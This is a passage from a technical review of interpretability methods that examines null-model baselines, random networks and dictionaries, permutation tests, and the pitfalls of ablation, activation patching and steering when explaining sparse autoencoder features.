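A score is reliable if repeating the test gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know. Van der Ben and colleagues state that they tested only reliability. Chen points out that their design can't detect a cue that is present in every version of the test, because such a cue adds no variation. The cue might even make the scores more repeatable.

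The same is true of a confounded explanation. The latent from the earlier crossed design responds to the word "wait" but hardly to backtracking. If the test passages are worked solutions in which writers nearly always use "wait" when they give up on a plan, the explanation "the writer abandons a plan" will score well in every draw, with every scorer and in any paraphrase. Three explainers may also produce it, since they are all given passages with the same confounder. If this explanation and "the word 'wait'" lead to different predictions on only 2 of 100 passages, their accuracies can differ by at most 2 percentage points. Comparing it with a mismatched explanation, such as one about cooking, won't reveal the error, because the mismatched explanation would score much worse than both.

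A language model can also write new text from the explanation, to test whether the text activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this measurement to train a model that writes explanations. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's explanation was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it gave an activation of 0. The trained model's explanation named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and the resulting text gave an activation of 135.54. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the trained model's explanations had a success rate of 46%, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations.

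This test is good at exposing vague explanations, but a confounded one can pass it. A language model asked to write about someone abandoning a plan may well include the word "wait", and the latent will activate. The Dart explanation has a similar weakness because it lists so many terms that a text containing all of them doesn't show which ones the latent responds to. Generating texts for all four cells of the crossed design would separate the two explanations of the "wait" latent.

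## Comparison with random networks and random dictionaries

A confounded explanation can score well every time someone repeats the test, so another check is to run the same analysis on a null model, a comparison system that lacks the claimed structure. If the analysis finds the structure in the null model too, finding it in the real system is weak evidence that it exists. A drug trial with a placebo group uses the same reasoning.

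The null model has to go through every step of the analysis, including selection. If a researcher reports the best of 32,000 latents from the real network, the fair comparison is with the best of 32,000 from the null model, not a typical one.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used a null model of this kind in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed a dead salmon photographs of people and compared its brain signal during viewing with the signal at rest. Of 8,064 voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides space), 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, compared with about eight expected by chance. Several of the 16 formed a cluster in the brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, none passed, even with the threshold relaxed to 0.25.

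Statisticians already knew that uncorrected tests produce false positives, but many researchers still didn't correct their tests. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) used corrections, but only 9 of 42 presentations in one conference poster session did. Every active voxel in a dead salmon is a false positive, whereas nobody can tell which ones are false in a living subject.

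However, a null model can only reveal errors that also occur in it. A living person in a scanner may move slightly whenever a photograph appears, which also changes the signal. The dead salmon didn't move, so scanning it couldn't reveal that error.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map shows the attribution scores of an image's pixels as a picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

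Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The absolute scores still resembled the original ones, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, which someone looking only at the picture would have missed.

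The outline remains partly because these methods multiply by the input, as in the watermark study, and partly because of the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a small network with one random filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The set of active units is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map outlines objects even though the network is untrained. An ordinary edge detector produced very similar pictures.

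*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds this comparison. Suppose every photograph shows one bird against a plain sky. A good map of the trained network and a map of edges will both highlight the bird, so they will look alike even if the method follows the network closely. Pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label, would give a fairer test. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a method that returned pure noise would pass.

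### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
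- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training started
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for each token every time it occurs, so that "cat" never has the same vector twice.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each SAE and was then given the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance, which shows that the test isn't so easy that any SAE passes. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Measures of reconstruction were broadly similar for trained and random networks, and training some SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

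One measure did separate them. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$ in its strongest examples, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. In the random models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

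The control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of meaning. But some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a high explanation score, whereas in the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

In layer 20 of a random network, the three passages that activated one latent most strongly mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The explainer described the latent as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. A reader who saw only this explanation might well take the latent for an abstract feature.

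### What a random network preserves

These results are less surprising if we consider what randomising the weights leaves intact. Suppose the input is a sparse combination $z$ of directions $D$, plus some noise $e$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + e \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + We$$

The directions have changed, but the same entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE may be able to recover them from $Wx$ too. Text is sparse from the start, because each position holds one of about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had 262,144 latents, more than five per token, so many latents could each respond to a single word. The control destroys this structure by giving a token a different vector each time it appears.

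Random networks may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed structured data and unstructured noise through a small random network, and an SAE could reconstruct the network's outputs for the noise almost as sparsely as its outputs for the data. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

A high explanation score is therefore evidence that a latent responds to something describable. A latent in a random network can do this too, and may really respond to "Stark", so the score doesn't show that the model learned the feature during training.

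Equal average scores also don't show that the two kinds of network contain the same features. A forum reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that the scores are probably similar because single-token latents are the easiest to explain. It quotes an earlier study with a random control. The researchers in that study could find few sensible interpretations for the random model's other latents, and concluded that training creates richer structure. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier results in which trained networks did better. In one, explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer models. In the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in chess models after training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

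### Random dictionaries for a trained network

The null model can also be an untrained SAE instead of a random network. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs on the image model CLIP with an untrained one. The untrained SAE scored higher on one measure, CKNNA, which is a good reason not to use CKNNA to choose between SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, each with one part held at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, each latent always adds the same random direction to the reconstruction. With a frozen encoder, a random direction determines what activates each latent, although the threshold can still change. In the version they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting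 points.

In the main results, the frozen versions scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing. Interpretability is a language model's accuracy in the detection test. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. In the editing test, the researchers copy latents from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

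The table gives the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder is close to the trained SAE in probing but far behind in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is close in editing but far behind in probing. Choosing the best of three baselines separately for each test is a selection effect, this time in favour of the null model. Across 30 comparisons with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With so few runs, the lack of a significant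 difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

A baseline also has to leave the part of the SAE being tested untrained. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder, so it is a weak null model for these two tests. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better one, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score was still 0.638, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

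An edit that does nothing gets an editing score of about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart. Near-ties in this range mostly show that the edits had little effect. The tie on layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, because the trained and soft-frozen SAEs both scored well above 0.5 there.

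### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE cannot have learned the model's real features. They calculate that in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the probability that any of 73,728 random directions starts within cosine 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, but a latent can capture a good deal of a feature without getting that close to it.

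Let $w_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

which also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature. A cosine of 0.8 sounds like hardly any movement, but it is an angle of 37 degrees. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as partly trained than as random.

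Stricter limits let latents learn less. A latent that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with its starting direction can still reach 0.44 with a feature at right angles to that direction, and with a minimum of 0.95 it can reach 0.31. At 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691, while the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. Much of the performance remained under this strict limit, which supports the researchers' view that these tests don't require accurate directions. But the fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of random directions, and its editing score of 0.554 was not far above that of an edit that does nothing.

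The decoder directions of ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their initial values, at least early in training. After 5% of its training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs mainly learn to choose well from a large set of nearly random directions.

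### Known features in synthetic data

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active in each example. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

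When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The researchers then made some features much more common than others, with probabilities from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

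The second result occurs because, with these probabilities, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance without finding the other features. This matters for safety research if the features of interest, such as deception, are rare.

It is less clear how closely the artificial data resemble a real network. The features were independent, which should make them easier to find, but they were also dense. Twenty were active in 100 dimensions, about three times the density of 160 active latents in Gemma's 2,304. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the true directions best. It didn't show the same advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained version as they did for the other SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the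 tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random seed, or disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The simulation scores that depended on which passages the researchers drew are an example.
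- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This would happen if someone looked for a single direction when the network spreads a concept over a curved surface.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim: a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

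The paper illustrates the first and last with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the main components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's result, because the probe really can predict sentiment. Averaging the token vectors of a sentence preserves information about which words it contains, even when the vectors are random, and a word like "terrible" is often enough to predict the sentiment. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network computed the sentiment.

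### A test against random networks

To check for this, the paper compares the real network with many random ones. A researcher runs the complete analysis on the real network and on $B$ null models, and records the same score $T$ each time. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 added to each number counts the real network itself. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p would be at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of random networks, but with $B$ of them the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19.

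The researchers tried this with three kinds of probe and 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers on top of the trained embeddings lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layer.

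A failed test doesn't show that the trained network lacks the information. In the sentiment experiment, the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a task that can't be solved from individual words might have separated the trained and random networks better. Researchers should also report the size of the difference, because random networks can score so similarly to one another that a small improvement is highly statistically significant.

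### Choosing a null model

Null models differ in what they leave intact, and each therefore answers a different question.

| Null model | What it leaves intact | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the method do this well with meaningless labels? |
| Rotated activations | The distances and angles between activation vectors | Are the individual neurons special, or would other axes do as well? |
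| Random layers with trained embeddings | The vectors for single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| All weights random | The text and the architecture | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Early checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Did later training contribute? |
| Random dictionary | The trained network | Did the SAE need to learn its directions? |

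The wrong null model can make a test useless. Rotation multiplies every activation vector by the same random rotation matrix. If an ordinary linear probe's weights are rotated in the same way, its predictions stay exactly the same, so the probe would always score as well on this null model as on the real network. Rotation is a good choice for testing a claim about single neurons. The random directions in the BERT study served a similar purpose.

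Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers. If the result survives, it probably doesn't depend on what that block learned.

Like control tasks, these null models don't remove a confounder. In the film-script example, a feature for informal speech would also score higher than features from random networks if training had made the network better at recognising style.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

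Null models don't solve non-identifiability either, because two incompatible explanations can both beat them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

Suppose a researcher looks for the part of this network that produces the output, and tests each candidate by setting everything outside it to 0. The candidates $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, which no reasonable preference for simplicity can break because the two nodes are interchangeable.

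Further interventions can separate the candidate explanations. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1. The explanation $\{B\}$ predicts 0, because it leaves $A$ out. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A, B\}$ remains. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until someone finds those interventions.

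Non-identifiability can also arise when the evidence consists only of predictions, as with probes and SAEs. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, as the synthetic data showed. Researchers usually address this by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by requiring a simpler probe. This adds an assumption, which they should report.

### Objections

One objection is that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical. A second objection comes from researchers who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. They still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, and the two-node example shows that a perfect fit may not be enough.

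Others prefer to judge explanations by whether they are useful in practice. This avoids arguments about the one true explanation, but a practical benchmark also needs a baseline. In the editing test, for example, doing nothing scores about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not show that an explanation is useful.

Computing time is a bigger problem than the paper suggests. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes little computing, and using 20 random networks is practical for a probe. But Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each SAE, so 20 null SAEs would take about 240 hours for a single layer. A researcher who can run only two or three can still report how much the trained SAE outperforms them, but without a useful p-value.

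The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems reasonable if the researcher presents the result as a hypothesis. Someone who browses latents and finds one that seems to represent deception doesn't need 20 random networks to justify a closer look, but would need a comparison before claiming that the model learned to represent deception.

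## Testing a feature by intervening on it

A feature can score above every random baseline and still play no part in the model's answer. Researchers test whether it plays a part by changing its activation and watching the output. Because the text stays the same, differences in topic, style or length between two sets of text cannot explain the result. But interventions have their own confounders, since it is hard to change one feature without changing something else.

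### Ablation, patching and steering

Let $h$ be the activation vector at one position, $a$ a latent's activation there, and $d$ the direction its decoder adds. The three usual interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - a\,d$$

$$\text{patching: } h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha\,d$$

Ablation sets the latent to zero. Patching replaces the activation's component along a unit vector $v$ with its value from a run on another text. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation, with the same $\alpha$ for every text.

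Zero is a natural value for an SAE latent, because latents are inactive on most tokens, but it is often unnatural for a neuron. The neuron's average can also be unnatural. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which no input produces. Another mistake is to replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction minus the latent, because this also removes everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without.

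If the output changes, the change to the activation mattered, but the explanation of the feature may still be wrong. Suppose a latent detects the word "wait" and also makes the model more likely to write it. When a researcher steers this latent, the model writes "Wait, let me check that" and then checks its work, which looks like reflection. But a second thought usually follows the word "wait" in the training text, so the word alone may be enough to produce one. The researcher could insert "wait" without steering, or steer while blocking the word, and see in which case the model reconsiders. (Many of the candidate reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested responded to cue words like this.)

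Answer labels can cause the same confusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test that swapped the output labels but kept the task the same. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but the steering effect did not reverse with it, so part of the effect was tied to a particular label rather than to the correct answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average standardised effect, measured against random vectors of equal length, was 4.94 with the original answer format and about zero with the reversed one.

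### A patch that switches on an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can make a direction look important even if the model doesn't normally use it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies with the concept but affects nothing. The second affects the output but is 0 on every input. Patching either one alone does nothing, because the first has no effect and the second only exchanges 0 for 0. But consider the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from a source at (−1, 0) into (1, 0):

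$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never has on real inputs. This changes the output, even though the difference between the two texts was in the first coordinate.

The output can even change in the expected way. In the paper's toy network, an input $x$ produces the activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. Patching the third coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal of the first two coordinates instead gives the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is again 5, so the output doesn't show which patch was made.

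Researchers are likely to find such directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. Many layers meet the conditions for such directions to exist. In GPT-2 small, for example, an MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each position separately) has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later.

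### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in two real models. The first case is a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to" with the name "Mary". The model partly relies on which name came first. Earlier researchers had concluded that attention heads (components that move information between positions) pass on this information, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

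The researchers trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured the drop in the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as a percentage of the original preference, in log-odds. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers "John".

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
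|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later components" means the three heads that copy the name into the answer, and the trained direction works almost as well without the part those heads ignore. In the MLP, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The test sentences used new names and templates, so the direction was not simply overfitted to its training examples. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

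The second case is about facts in the larger GPT2-XL. Patching along a trained direction from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" could make the model answer "Rome". Removing the ignored part of the direction again eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

This may explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits are close to interventions on a single direction. Without the ignored part, these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

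### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these effects as "simply facts about how networks work". Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have an ignored part. To show this, they apply the test to the third coordinate of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. Without its ignored part, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

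That figure depends on the vector's length. The remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. The remaining part of the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and both remaining parts lie along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, which supports the reply's broader point but not its 20% figure. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which outputs 768 numbers.

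Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases. They take this as a failure to find anything, since they have seen about 85% in their own work. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction. This is correct, but the average preference for "Mary" was about 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% on the log scale leaves about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction in one layer, even though "Mary" is still the more likely answer. Their criticism of the second case is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to produce that answer.

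Makelov and colleagues also consider that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names, with effects that normally cancel. Patching one would then disrupt a real cancellation. They think this is unlikely, partly because the random weights gave the same result, and partly because such a cancellation would have to exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

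Both sides agree about the arithmetic, and much of the dispute is about what a successful patch proves. The patch supports the claim that someone can influence the answer through this direction. But the −8% is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally gets the order of the names from this MLP, and the original warning seems right on this point. It is still unclear how often real layers contain effects that cancel, and which units are the natural ones to test. In the toy network, for example, rotating the axes makes the diagonal the coordinate that carries the signal, and the old third coordinate then looks like the illusion.

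*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effects of learned directions with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Even the good direction in the residual stream has too large an effect by this standard, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. Training a direction for its effect can evidently exaggerate the influence of something the model does use, so papers should also report the whole-activation figure.

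### When removing a feature changes nothing

Ablation can also miss real causes. Mueller illustrates this with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds none. The same can happen with two latents if the output levels off. For example, if the output is $\min(a_1 + a_2, 1)$ and both latents are at 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0.

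With backup behaviour, the second cause contributes little until the first is gone. In the task with Mary and John, some attention heads normally copy the name, and when researchers ablate those heads, others take over. This makes the ablated heads look less important than they are. If a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities), and backup heads add 2 once it is gone, the logit falls by only 1. If researchers held the later heads at their original activations, the logit would fall by the full 3. They can find the backups by ablating the first heads and then repeating the search.

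Mueller recommends adding features where they are inactive as well as removing them where they are active, because the two tests miss different things:

| How two latents produce an output | Remove one when both are active | Add one when neither is active |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | The output appears |
| Both are needed | The output disappears | No change |

Another way to detect redundancy is to ablate two latents separately and then together. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the output, the interaction is

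$$I = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

If ablating each latent alone lowers the output by 0.1 and ablating both lowers it by 2.0, then $I$ is 1.8, and either latent can largely compensate for the loss of the other. But a dictionary of 32,000 latents has about 512 million pairs, so researchers have to choose which to test, for example by starting with latents that have similar decoder directions or by building up a set one latent at a time. They also need to compare the result with the results of ablating other pairs, since removing two latents is a larger change than removing one.

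Simultaneous causes are less well documented than backup behaviour, and it isn't clear how often ablation misses them. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated them in a large language model, and that effects usually add together, in which case single ablations would reveal each cause.

A feature can also affect another feature without much affecting the final answer. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged therefore doesn't show that the feature has no effect on other features. Marks and colleagues found a latent in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but their graph didn't show what activated it. Mueller repeated the analysis using this latent's activation, rather than the model's answer, as the outcome. This revealed a chain from latents for particular numbers, through latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences.

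### Are single-token features necessary?

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues ran a very large set of ablations on single-token latents, the simplest kind. Each of these latents responds to one word and its variants, so there is little doubt about what activates it. The researchers picked latents whose decoder direction closely matches one token's embedding, removed each latent wherever it was active in 4,096 passages, and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other latents from the same SAE with average activations within a factor of two of the tested latent's.

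After correction for multiple tests, the logit fell significantly more than it did for the controls in 178 of 208 layers. Part of this might result from how the researchers selected the latents, because subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding could lower that token's logit almost automatically. They therefore also compared the latents with controls that were equally aligned with an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

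"Necessary" is a strong word for effects of this size. In Gemma-2-2B's GemmaScope SAEs, ablating a latent lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. A fall of 0.262 reduces the token's odds by about 23%. About half of the latents were for ordinary nouns, and only 13% of their ablations changed the logit by more than 0.1. The experiment measured the token's logit wherever the latent was active, whether or not that token was the right prediction, so it shows that these latents support their tokens but not that the model needs them to predict text well.

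The damage also differed by depth. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while ablations in late layers changed the output more directly.

Cho and colleagues report that 96% to 98% of ablations with LlamaScope SAEs left the token's rank within twice its original value, compared with 62% to 71% with GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. They interpret this stability as redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing one, but the rank would also stay the same if the latent had contributed little. Ablating the latent together with its closest neighbours could distinguish these explanations.

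The comparison is also confounded by the choice of model. The LlamaScope figures come from Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, and the GemmaScope figures from Gemma models, although the abstract describes a contrast on the same base model. A comparison of two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models gives better evidence. On Gemma 3 1B, for example, the ablations had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope. So the choice of SAE seems to matter, though it remains uncertain how much of the difference between LlamaScope and GemmaScope comes from the SAEs.

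### What activates a feature and what it does

The encoder direction that activates a latent and the decoder direction that it adds can call for different explanations, although for single-token latents the same word usually describes both what activates the latent and what it does to the output. A strong response to a concept is a poor guide to a feature's effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far two sets of examples differed in their activations and how well steering with that difference worked. An older study of image networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that ablating highly selective units did little damage. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better.

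Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the input and output sides of latents using only the model's weights. They multiplied each encoder direction by the input embeddings to find the tokens most likely to activate the latent, and each decoder direction by the output embeddings to find the tokens it promotes. They counted a latent as token-like on one side if its top tokens there were similar to each other and stood out clearly from the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents were token-like on the input side and almost none on the output side. By the last layer, over half were token-like on the output side and almost none on the input side. If we explain an early latent by the word that activates it, we therefore shouldn't expect steering with that latent to produce the word.

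The researchers then ablated latents that were token-like on the output side. In 88% to 100% of pairs, this changed the logit more than ablating a control latent of matched norm that was active at the same position. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. However, they tested each latent on the prompt that activated it most strongly, while its control only had to be active on that prompt. If the controls had lower activations, ablating them removed less, which would explain part of the difference. Other latents mainly affected where the next layer attends, which an explanation in terms of words would leave out.

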